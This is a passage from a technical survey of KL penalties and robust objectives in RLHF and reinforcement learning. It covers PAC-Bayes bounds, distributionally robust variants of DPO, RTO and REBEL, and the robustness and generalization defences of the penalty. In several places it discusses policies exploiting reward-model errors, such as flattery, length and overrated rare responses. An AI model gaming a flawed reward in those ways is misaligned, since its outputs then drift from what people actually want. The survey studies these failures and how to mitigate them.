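Theorists avoid this by letting prompts share parameters. A distribution over a network's parameters θ then determines the responses to all prompts together. Learning about one prompt can change the response to another without adding a separate term to the divergence, so the divergence need not grow with the number of prompts.

It now measures something different, though. Give each of d parameters a standard normal prior, and let ρ be normal with standard deviation s and a mean shifted by a vector v. Then

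$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)=\frac{\|v\|^2}{2}+\frac d2\big(s^2-\log s^2-1\big).$$

With 1,000 parameters and no shift, the divergence is 318 nats if s is 0.5 and 4,105 nats if s is 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the margins are 0.13 and 0.45. Much of the margin therefore depends on how precisely the network's parameters must be set. This precision depends on the network's design, and the training penalty on responses does not account for it.

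Even with only two parameters, the divergence between distributions over parameters can be large while the divergence between distributions over behaviour is zero. Suppose behaviour depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, and training raises the mean of θ₁ by 10 and lowers the mean of θ₂ by 10 without changing the variances. The parameter distributions before and after training are 100 nats apart, but the distribution of the sum, and so of behaviour, is the same.

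Passing two distributions through the same network can't increase their KL divergence, so after averaging over θ, the divergence over actions is at most the divergence over parameters. But a penalty on the divergence over actions doesn't limit the divergence over parameters, and most PAC-Bayes theorems about trained policies concern the parameters.

### Learning from logged decisions

One line of work uses a prior close to the reference policy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, studies systems, such as recommenders, that learn from a log of past decisions. The log records a reward only for the action taken. The logging policy, π0, made those decisions. Aouali writes a new policy as a random draw from a set of maps from contexts to actions, as above, and centres the prior on the parameters of π0.

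To estimate the value of a new policy π from the log, one multiplies each recorded reward by π(a|x)/π0(a|x). These weights become very large for actions that π0 seldom took. Aouali's method instead divides by π0(a|x)^α, with α at most 1, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Two terms in Aouali's bound increase with the distance of the policy π from π0. The first is a KL divergence over parameters, which accounts for choosing the policy after seeing the log. The second is a variance term with no KL divergence, which grows when π favours actions that are rare under π0. Aouali notes that the exact second moment would have π squared where his proof has π. With α = 1 and all rewards equal to 1, the exact second moment is the coverage coefficient of π.

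In experiments on four image data sets, the system guessed a label and learned only whether the guess was right. Aouali trained the logging policy, which also set the centre of the prior, on 5% of the data and the new policies on the other 95%. This kept the prior independent of the data used in the bound. Policies trained by optimizing his bound did better than those trained with earlier bounds for clipped weights, except when the logging policy chose uniformly at random. In separate tests with up to a million actions, his weights still did better than clipped ones, but by modest margins.

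### A bound for RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply PAC-Bayes methods to language-model training. Developers estimate the KL penalty by averaging log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over sampled responses, and they often clip each logarithm to the range [−τ, τ] because a few extreme values can destabilize training. Tang and colleagues ask how far the resulting objective can be from the objective with the true reward and the exact penalty, when the former is measured on m prompts with k sampled responses each. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and split the gap into three parts.

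The first is sampling error, and it is at most

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log(8/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log(8/\delta)}{2mk}}\right).$$

Here ρ and ρ0 are distributions over the model's parameters, and the prior ρ0 must be independent of the prompts and responses in the evaluation. The divergence corrects for choosing a model after seeing the evaluation results. If a developer evaluates 20 fixed checkpoints and keeps the best, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

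The second part, reward shift, arises because the reward model learned from one distribution of prompts and responses while the policy produces another. Tang and colleagues bound it by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times the square root of the coverage coefficient, averaged over ρ. The bound follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the χ² penalty, extended to changes in the prompts. The last part, clipping error, is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the logarithms.

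More prompts shrink the sampling term but not the shift term. For example, let β = 0.1, τ = 5, k = 4 and δ = 0.05, with a divergence over parameters of 10 nats, a root-mean-square reward-model error of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 4. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling term is 0.082 and the shift term is 0.2. With a million prompts, the sampling term falls to 0.008 and the shift term stays at 0.2. Reducing the shift term requires a more accurate reward model, or comparisons of responses closer to those the policy now gives.

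The KL penalty on responses does little to tighten the bound in this theorem. Tang and colleagues measure reward shift by comparing two objectives that both include the penalty, so it cancels. In the sampling term, a larger β loosens the bound because the penalty must also be estimated. A larger β may still keep the coverage coefficient down in practice by holding the policy near π0, but the theorem doesn't show this. A limit on KL divergence also does not imply a useful limit on χ² divergence. In the earlier example of a machine that might catch fire, a change with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats had a χ² divergence of 100.

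Tang and colleagues draw practical advice from the result. For a fixed policy, the best clipping threshold clips about 4.4% of the logarithms with 10,000 prompts and four responses each, and about 0.44% with a million prompts. If every response costs the same to generate, one response per prompt makes the best use of a budget. They offer no rule for the number of comparisons, although the shift term depends on the comparisons. They also acknowledge that the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward usually can't be observed from pairwise preferences.

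### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In other reinforcement learning, the data are sequences in which each state depends on the last, so Hoeffding's lemma for independent draws does not apply. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, replace it with an inequality for Markov chains. Their bound grows with the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer matters. It also uses the fact that late steps have little effect on the average discounted return. Changing the reward at step i of one recorded trajectory out of T alters that average by at most γ^(i−1)/T times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. According to Zitouni and colleagues, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning scaled so badly with the discount factor that they were numerically useless for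 long problems.

Zitouni and colleagues' algorithm, PB-SAC, adds the bound to soft actor-critic training. It periodically updates a distribution over policy parameters to improve the bound and uses draws from that distribution to guide exploration. They report informative bounds on several simulated control tasks and performance competitive with other leading methods.

PB-SAC uses both kinds of divergence. Soft actor-critic's entropy bonus acts as a divergence penalty on actions, and the PAC-Bayes term adds a divergence between distributions over parameters. The certificate comes from the PAC-Bayes term.

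### The choice of prior

Even where actions are the hypotheses, the bound holds for any prior that the learner fixes in advance, so it can't show that π0 is a good prior. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate the general point with a puzzle. A function on the integers 0 to 18 takes the value 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. The rule f(x) = x gives 0. A cubic rule, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three points and gives 9. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 functions that excludes the other rule. The cubic's family seems tailored to the data because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the cubic's leading terms, but they point out that the two families have the same formal status.

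If a uniform prior on either family is fixed before the data, the penalty for choosing one function is log 361, or 5.9 nats. Both priors therefore give the same margin between sample loss and true loss, but only one of the families can contain the right answer. Ebtekar and colleagues make the general point that theory can justify using a small class to prevent overfitting, but does not identify which small class will fit the next problem. They argue that past experience doesn't settle this either, because learning which priors work is itself a learning problem that needs its own prior.

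For the charity, a penalty towards its usual mix of letters therefore has the same statistical justification as a penalty towards any other mix it could have written down beforehand. The usual mix is the better choice only if good letters are already common in it. If the best draft makes up one letter in a thousand, sending it every time gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the usual mix. If it makes up half of them, the divergence is 0.7 nats. The bound accounts for that difference correctly, but the charity's reason to expect the smaller number has to come from what it knows about its letters.

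## Robust objectives in language-model training

A developer who doubts that a penalty for leaving π0 offers enough protection can add an explicit adversary to the training objective. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with methods that already had some kind of KL penalty. In most of their experiments, the robust method and its baseline share that penalty, so the difference in their results measures the adversary's effect and is only indirect evidence about why the ordinary penalty helps.

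### Giving more weight to high losses

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) builds on reinforced token optimization (RTO), which rewards individual tokens as well as the whole response. The token rewards come from a second model trained with DPO, minus the usual penalty, a multiple of log(π/π0). At each round the current policy answers a batch of prompts. Jin and colleagues cut each response into at most eight spans, at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, because such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. Standard RTO lowers the average loss. In the robust version, an adversary first redistributes weight among the spans, within a KL ball around the original weights, and training then lowers the reweighted average.

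The worst weights are the original ones multiplied by exp(L/λ) and rescaled to sum to 1, where L is a span's loss and λ is set so that the adversary uses its whole radius. Suppose four spans start with equal weight, three with a loss of 0 and one with a loss of 1. At the radius of 0.01 used in the experiments, the adversary raises the fourth span's weight from 25% to 31% and lowers each of the others to 23%.

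At the start of an update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, which estimates how much better the token was than the policy's usual choice at that point. A high loss here means that the token was estimated to be worse than usual, not quite that it was difficult. The reweighting therefore makes training discourage bad steps more and reinforce good ones less.

A second version uses a χ² ball, for which the worst average loss is at most the mean plus √ε standard deviations. With a radius of 0.1, this adds up to 0.32 standard deviations, compared with about 0.14 for the KL ball. The two versions differ in strength as well as shape, so comparing them can't show which divergence is better.

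Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and measured the percentage of correct answers on five tests:

| Test | RTO | With KL ball | With χ² ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K with a prompt to reason in steps | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
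| GPQA, graduate science | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The largest gains came on GSM8K, the test closest to the training data, and the gains on Spanish and science were small. When the researchers trained on GSM8K's own training problems instead, the robust versions did no better than RTO (80.1% and 79.8%, against 80.2%). Some mismatch between training and testing may therefore be needed for a benefit, but the benefit did not grow with the mismatch. The KL ball gives no reason to expect that growth, because reweighting parts of answers to the training prompts can't produce a new problem or language, just as reweighting past days couldn't produce the flood.

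Each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest gain on MATH-500 is 22 more problems solved out of 500. Jin and colleagues also write that every non-robust method scored below RTO on at least one mathematics test, but their own figures show that FlowRL, a non-robust method, scored at least as high as RTO on all of them.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary RLHF, they applied the same reweighting to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with a simpler reward that left out the token-level rewards from the DPO model. On the familiar problems of GSM8K, the KL version scored 77.0%, compared with 73.2% for plain PPO. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the KL version scored 15.8% and the χ² version 14.2%, both below plain PPO's 17.0%.

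In programming tests with Qwen3-8B, the KL version raised RTO's score on the MBPP benchmark from 60.6% to 70.2%. But supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example solutions, already reached 69.4%, so the adversary mostly reversed a drop that RTO had caused. On HumanEval, the KL version lost 2.4 points.

### The same reweighting in a regression

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) apply exponential reweighting to a different loss. Their method, which first appeared in 2025, builds on REBEL, an algorithm that draws two responses to each prompt and compares their reward-model scores. REBEL then adjusts the policy to make the change in the responses' log-odds proportional to the difference in scores, with the squared error as the loss. Each update approximates KL-penalized choice with the previous update's policy as the reference,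 so the penalty limits the size of each step but sets no fixed limit on the total distance from π0.

The adversary may change the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and score differences within a KL, χ² or Wasserstein ball. In the practical KL version, Sahu and Wells fix the penalty coefficient λ and let the radius vary. The squared errors shrink as the fit improves, so the reweighting becomes weaker. The Wasserstein version instead penalizes the loss's sensitivity to small changes in an example.

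A large error in this regression means that the policy does not yet fit the reward model's scores. If the reward model badly overrates a response, the robust version gives that example more weight until the policy matches the inflated score. This adversarial reweighting protects against a poor fit to the scores, but it can also make the policy follow the reward model's errors more closely.

The main comparison involves a real shift, because Sahu and Wells trained on prompts from HelpSteer2, with scores from a reward model, and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate data set of human comparisons. They also tested two robust forms of DPO from *Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which the adversary changes the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Each entry below is the percentage of test pairs for which training moved the odds towards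 the response people preferred.

| Method and model | No adversary | Wasserstein ball | KL ball | χ² ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 1B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 74.1 | not tested |
| DPO, Llama 8B | 72.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 | not tested |
| REBEL, Llama 1B | 73.8 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, Llama 8B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Every adversary improved the results at both model sizes, by 1.3 to 3.5 points. The reported uncertainties are between 1.1 and 1.6 points per entry, so the gains for DPO are less certain than those for REBEL. There is no matching test on data from the training source, so it is unclear whether the gain is specific to a shift. The measure also covers only how a model ranks responses that someone else wrote, and a model can rank those correctly while writing poor ones itself.

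In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the reward mixed a score for anger with a score for fear. Training used 10% anger, and the tests used every proportion. The robust policies kept more of their reward as the mixture changed, and the χ² version's reward varied the least. When the mixture is a weighted average, any fixed policy's expected reward changes linearly with the weights, so a constant reward means only that the policy scores about equally on both emotions.

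Sahu and Wells also point out a gap in earlier convergence proofs for robust DPO, including those of Xu and colleagues. The proofs apply bounds that hold for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data, a mistake that PAC-Bayes proofs avoid through a change of measure. Sahu and Wells repair this and show that, for simple policies with d parameters and n examples, the squared error in the parameters falls roughly as d/n. The theorem describes how quickly training approaches the best robust policy, but it does not establish whether that policy is good under the true reward.

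### Changing labels and prompts

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but on a finite data set it need not keep the policy near π0, and neither changing β nor reweighting fixes this. Let M be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. DPO's loss for that pair is log(1 + exp(−M)), which keeps falling as M grows. If each pair has one label, the best fit is therefore an infinite M at every β.

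Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, let an adversary flip up to a share ε of the labels. The worst-case loss is then

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon\max(M,0),$$

which has its minimum at M = log((1 − ε)/ε) when ε is between zero and one half. With ε at 5%, the target is 2.9, and training no longer gains by pushing M further. At β = 0.1 that still allows the log-odds to move by 29 nats, so the limit is loose. But here the explicit adversary does a job that many people expect the KL penalty to do.

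Their method has two more adversaries. One changes the proportions of groups in the data, within a limit on total variation. The other shifts the numerical representation of each prompt, within a Wasserstein ball. The response pairs stay fixed, and each adversary has its own radius. Jian and Yang built tests for all three shifts from a data set of emotional text. They used clusters as groups, synonyms to alter the prompts, and a different mixture of rewards to alter the labels. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly, with the worst group in parentheses.

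| What changes at test time | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.9 (77.8) | 84.9 (84.1) | 87.0 (85.1) |
| Group proportions | 81.8 (76.2) | 82.7 (78.9) | 84.6 (81.7) |
| Prompts | 83.2 (77.0) | 85.1 (82.2) | 85.5 (82.6) |
| Labels | 82.9 (78.2) | 84.0 (81.5) | 85.4 (82.3) |
| All three | 82.6 (76.4) | 84.2 (78.8) | 85.3 (79.9) |

On Qwen, Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein DPO showed the tradeoff expected of a robust method. It averaged 2 points below plain DPO without a distribution shift and 0.9 to 1.9 points above it with one. But on Llama-3.2-1B, its average was lower than plain DPO's in all five conditions. TPO avoided the no-shift loss on Qwen, and Jian and Yang report that it had the best average on both models.

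An adversary did not always help most against the shift it was designed for. When only the labels changed, a version with only the prompt adversary scored 85.0% on Qwen, compared with 83.3% for a version with only the label adversary. Robustness to one shift may help with another, or the adversaries may act as general regularizers whose effect has little to do with the shift that motivated them.

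Jian and Yang also flipped labels in the training data. A method designed for random flips did best when the flips were random, but TPO did best at high flip rates when an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest differences in reward. In a separate test on standard benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score rose from 75.4% to 79.6%, with little change in general knowledge.

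In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) let the adversary change only the labels. They argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, but disagreement among annotators persists. An adversary who can also reweight unlikely prompts makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, requires an estimate q of the probability that people prefer one response, for instance from several votes or a reward model. Within a χ² ball of radius ε, the adversary can move this probability by at most √(εq(1 − q)). At ε = 0.03, it can lower 0.70 to 0.62. With one label per pair and no smoothing, q is 0 or 1, so the adversary can't move it and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

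Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after flipping each training preference with a fixed probability. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a reward model scored the trained model's response above the preferred response in the data.

| Flip probability | DPO | DPO-PRO, ε = 0.008 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
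| 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

The paper claims that DPO-PRO performed best at every noise level on this kind of measure, but plain DPO beat all three versions at a noise level of 0.3. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, DPO was ahead at 0 and 0.3 and behind only at 0.6.

When labels are flipped with probability 0.6, a response that people would prefer 90% of the time is preferred only 42% of the time in the training data, so training favors the worse response. Any method that learns less from the labels should then do less harm, including one that stays nearer to π0. The result at 0.6 is therefore evidence for caution in general rather than for a χ² ball over labels in particular.

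In a second task, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions used to decide which women in a maternal health programme receive phone calls. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. When labels were flipped with probability 0.3, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. DPO-PRO's advantage under noise is large, but robustness to bad labels can't explain why it did so much better with bad labels than with good ones.

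### Changing the rewards

None of these adversaries directly changes the score a reward model gives to a new response, although self-induced shift causes harm through those scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) lets the adversary change rewards. Its ball contains distributions over reward functions, but because the agent's objective depends only on average reward, the adversary's problem reduces to changing the scores of the responses to each prompt by at most ε in total.

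The usual robust objective maximizes the worst expected reward, which for this set is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\varepsilon\max_a\pi(a).$$

The adversary uses its whole budget to lower the reward of the action that the agent takes most often, so the agent protects itself by spreading probability across actions. In the earlier example, the two actions have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Once the budget ε exceeds their difference of 0.3, the best policy takes each action half the time, and the rewards no longer affect the choice.

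The regret version compares the agent with the policy that would have been best under the changed rewards. Its worst case is

$$\varepsilon+\max_a\{r(a)-\varepsilon\pi(a)\}-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

Here the adversary raises the reward of a promising action that the agent neglects. At ε = 0.5, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret takes the first action 80% of the time, so it hedges but still uses the reward model's ranking. Its worst-case regret is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always taking the first action and 0.40 for an even split.

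In training, the regret method adds a bonus to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each response against others to the same prompt. The bonus favors responses that have high scores relative to how often the policy gives them. The highest quality reached during training, as measured by a separate "gold" reward model, was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the method that maximized worst-case reward. In this experiment, the standard kind of robust training therefore did worse than training without an adversary. These peak values don't show how far quality fell afterwards, which matters to a developer who can't see the gold score and so can't stop at the peak.

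The regret objective contains no KL penalty, but the method still uses KL divergence to set ε, which limits how much the adversary may change the scores. It raises ε in proportion to KL(π‖π0), so the limit loosens as the policy moves further from π0. The justification is the earlier bound on proxy error, with its log-moment term treated as a constant, so the rule makes sense only if the errors are light-tailed under π0.

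In one case, an adversary over rewards turns into another KL term. Fisch and colleagues (2025) find this for a pessimistic objective over a family of reward models, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. A short calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose the agent wants to improve on π0 under the worst model in the family, with the usual penalty. For any one reward model r, let π_r be π0 tilted by r/β. The best penalized improvement is

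$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

If the family also contains every weighted average of its members, the result is the same whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. The adversary then picks the model that makes the right side smallest, and the agent plays the corresponding π_r. If one reward model scores the first action 0.3 higher than the second and another scores it 1 higher, the agent uses the difference of 0.3. If two models rank the two actions in opposite orders, some weighted average of them scores both actions equally, and the agent stays at π0.

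The extra divergence has its arguments reversed, so it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that π0 sometimes takes. The comparison with π0 also strengthens the guarantee. Under the ordinary duality, a trained policy could meet its guarantee and still do worse than π0. Here the agent can always get an improvement of zero by keeping π0, so its best policy does at least as well as π0 under every model in the family.

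### Training without the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. They train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. DAPO, a widely used recipe from 2025, omits the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Flattery and needless length are much less likely to raise the score from a checker than from a reward model, so there is less proxy error to guard against. Some error remains because a wrong program can pass incomplete tests.

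Jin and colleagues included DAPO, which has no KL penalty, among their baselines. It scored 78.0% on GSM8K, while RTO and PPO both scored 73.2%. On the Spanish version, it scored 64.0%, behind RTO's 66.0% and PPO's 65.6%. These differences can't be attributed to the missing penalty, because DAPO also changes how training samples prompts and limits updates. Isolating the penalty's effect would require training one method at several values of β, including zero, and comparing the results with and without a distribution shift.

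Even without the penalty, PPO, GRPO and DAPO restrain each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to move much further in one round. But the next round starts from the new policy, so small steps can still add up to a large departure from π0.

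## Robustness and generalization compared as reasons for the penalty

Both defences of the KL penalty start by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to e/β, where e(a) is again the proxy error of action a. For every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\ \le\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\,e(a)/\beta}\big].$$

The first term on the right is the penalty. The second term depends on the errors under π0 but not on π, and the two defences differ in how they limit it.

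### Where the limit comes from

In the generalization proof, of which *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) gives a version, the data serve only to limit the second term. For the charity that chooses among draft letters, with m independent ratings between 0 and 1 for each draft, that term is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{8m\beta}+\beta\log\frac1\delta.$$

The robustness defence does not require a sample. It starts from a specified set of errors that the reward function might contain, and the second term is at most its largest value over that set. This bound holds with certainty if the actual error is in the set, but is not guaranteed otherwise.

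| | Generalization | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The sample, and the policy chosen after seeing it | The reward function, within a stated set |
| What the KL divergence is between | The learner's distribution over predictors and a prior fixed before the data (π and π0 only if actions are the predictors) | π and π0 |
| What sets β | The sample size, the rating scale, δ and the expected divergence | The assumed size and tail of the errors |
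| What more data from the same source do | Let β fall roughly as 1/√m | Nothing, unless they narrow the set of possible errors |
| When the defence fails | The prior depends on the data, or the scores that matter are not averages of independent ratings | The true reward lies outside the set |

The right-hand column concerns changes in the reward function only, since robustness to changes in the world does not supply a value for β.

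### A hundred times more data

For the charity, the generalization bound is tightest at β = 1/√(8m(KL + log(1/δ))), where m is the number of ratings. If KL and δ stay fixed, a hundred times as many ratings reduces this β to a tenth of its value.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses the same rate for preference data. Its theorem sets β to 1/√m for m preference pairs, and the shortfall from a comparison policy then also shrinks as 1/√m, provided that the data cover that policy. The comparison policy's divergence from π0 adds KL/√m to the shortfall, which is β times KL. The theorem therefore shows that β can shrink without harm, but the algorithm also chooses its rewards adversarially, and the protection may come from that choice.

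Now suppose that the charity's ratings contain a second kind of error. The raters are paid to read letters, and they like pushy ones more than donors do, however many raters the charity hires. The charity is willing to assume that these systematic errors have an exponential moment under π0 no larger than that of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.02. It can apply the inequality to each kind of error separately, with its own weight, and add the results:

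$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le(\beta_1+\beta_2)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{1}{8m\beta_1}+\beta_1\log\frac1\delta+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta_2}.$$

The best β₂ is σ/√(2KL), which does not depend on m. If the charity expects to move 3 nats from its usual mix and sets δ at 0.05, the sampling error adds at most 0.055 to the average error with 1,000 ratings per draft and at most 0.0055 with 100,000. The systematic error adds at most 0.049 in both cases.

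To see what this does to the letters, let pushy drafts make up 1% of the usual mix. They are worth 0.49 but their ratings settle at 0.52, while all other drafts are worth 0.50 and have ratings to match. (These errors are well within the charity's assumption at the β₂ it uses. The shares below leave out the remaining noise in the ratings.)

| | 1,000 ratings per draft | 100,000 ratings per draft |
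|---|---|---|
| β₁, for sampling error | 0.0046 | 0.00046 |
| β₂, for systematic error | 0.0082 | 0.0082 |
| Share of pushy letters if β = β₁ | 45% | almost 100% |
| Share of pushy letters if β = β₁ + β₂ | 5% | 9% |

A charity that follows only the generalization bound will send almost nothing but pushy letters as its data improves. The bound is still correct, but it limits only the gap between the sample average and what raters would say on average, and that gap is now small.

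But if the raters were right that pushy letters are worth 0.52, keeping the larger penalty, β₂, would leave the charity with an average of about 0.502 when it could have had 0.52.

The two defences therefore imply different relationships between the best β and the amount of data. A developer could test this by training policies at several values of β on data sets of different sizes and scoring them with a more trustworthy measure than the reward model. The best β should fall as 1/√m if sampling error is the whole problem, but fall at first and then level off if there is also systematic error. In the charity's bound, β₂ is the larger part once each draft has more than about 300 ratings.

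A nearly constant β would not show whether robustness or generalization is the reason for the penalty, however. In the problem that Huang and colleagues constructed, where the errors come from gaps in the data, a KL penalty has to stay above roughly R/log n, where n is the number of comparisons and R is the maximum reward. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons lowers that threshold by only 40%. To distinguish the two reasons, the developer would have to add comparisons of responses from the trained policy, which fill gaps in coverage but do not correct a preference that all the raters share.

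In practice, neither argument determines the value of β. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces β as a training hyperparameter and describes much of the research as working out how to use a "KL budget".

### Old data and new actions

The main argument for the robustness defence is that more data from π0 mostly improve the accuracy of scores for actions that π0 already takes often, whereas training moves the agent towards actions that π0 rarely takes. In the earlier example, π0 gives the overrated response one time in a million, and the trained policy gives it 55% of the time. A developer would need about three million samples from π0 for a 95% chance of seeing that response at least once, but only four from the trained policy. A penalty that shrinks as data from π0 accumulate would therefore weaken even though those data do little to reduce the risk from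 rare, overrated responses.

Someone who favours the generalization defence can reply that this is still a sampling problem, only with the samples in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues take that view, treating overoptimization as a symptom of inadequate coverage, which a developer can improve. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) studies learners who can collect new comparisons during training, and proposes sampling in two stages when π0 has good coverage. The coverage coefficient is then added to the number of comparisons required, whereas in earlier methods it multiplied that number. Ignoring constants, if 10,000 comparisons would be enough under perfect coverage and the coefficient is 100, the earlier methods need a million comparisons and the two-stage method needs 10,100.

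This reply works for errors that new comparisons can reveal. It fails for pushy letters and flattery, because new ratings favour flattering answers as much as the old ones did. How far the reply succeeds depends on how much of the proxy error comes from ignorance about rare responses and how much from flaws in the ratings. The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't be used to measure this split, since their "gold" reward model may share the raters' flaws.

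### Premises that someone can check

The generalization defence has the advantage that a careful developer can make its premises true. They can write down π0 before collecting any ratings, draw raters at random and keep them from influencing each other. β then follows from the sample size and a few stated numbers, and nobody has to guess how wrong the reward function might be.

The robustness defence has nothing comparable. To estimate the second term, the developer would need the true reward of a sample of responses from π0, but the exponential moment depends on the rarest responses. An audit of a thousand responses would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million response with an error of 20β. If the other scores were accurate, the estimate would then be zero instead of 6.19β.

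But a checkable premise is useful only if it passes the check. For language models it often fails on unusual responses, where the check matters most, because their scores are extrapolated rather than averaged from ratings. The formula for β also behaves oddly for a safeguard. If the charity asks for 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the best β falls from 0.0046 to 0.0036, because β multiplies log(1/δ) in the bound. A more cautious charity therefore penalizes movement less. The formula picks the β that gives the best guarantee for an expected divergence, which is not the same as the β that restrains the agent most when errors would be serious.

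A related objection applies to *Sharp Analysis*, which describes the penalty as fundamental for avoiding overfitting. It proves that learning with the penalty can need fewer samples than the 1/accuracy² of earlier analyses, but the objective it measures includes the penalty. Getting close to the best penalized policy with fewer samples is not evidence that this policy is the one people want.

### Guarantees for a changed environment

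Neither defence, as it stands, covers a change in the world between training and use. Alquier notes that most PAC-Bayes proofs still hold when each observation comes from a different distribution, as long as the target is the average loss over those same distributions. He writes that "there is still a lot of work to do" on the case where the predictor is then used on data from a new distribution.

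One approach is to use the Donsker–Varadhan formula twice. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, train robots on m example environments drawn from P and want a guarantee for any Q within ε nats of P. Costs lie between 0 and 1. The first use of the formula, with the adversary's price fixed at 1, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}]\le\varepsilon+\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\text{cost}}\big].$$

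The expectation on the right is over all environments in P, which nobody can observe. So they rescale exp(cost) to lie between 0 and 1 and apply an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to it, which is the second use:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\text{cost}}\big]\le\widehat{\mathbb{E}}\big[e^{\text{cost}}\big]+(e-1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here Ê is the average over the training environments, and ρ and ρ0 are distributions over control policies. One KL divergence is between policies and the other is between environments, and only the term containing the policy divergence shrinks as m grows.

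The experiment used a simulated ground robot that steers among 20 to 40 cylinders using a depth sensor. The cylinders in the test environments had an average radius 0.11 metres larger, which put Q 0.0819 nats from P. The final certificate uses a tighter calculation, which first bounds the collision rate under P and then finds the highest rate within 0.0819 nats of that bound.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, shifted | Actual rate, shifted | Guaranteed rate, no shift | Actual rate, no shift |
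|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.056 |

The last two columns are for a policy trained without the robust bound. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee under a shift would be no better than about 0.17, because that is the worst rate within 0.0819 nats of 0.055.

The guarantee is valid, but optimizing the robust objective did not require a different policy. As in the earlier case of decisions that only succeed or fail, the robust bound rises with the ordinary one, so the same ρ minimizes both. Applying the second step to the ordinary policy's guaranteed rates gives 0.25 with 500 environments, which is better than the robust policy's certificate, and 0.187 with 10,000, which is almost the same.

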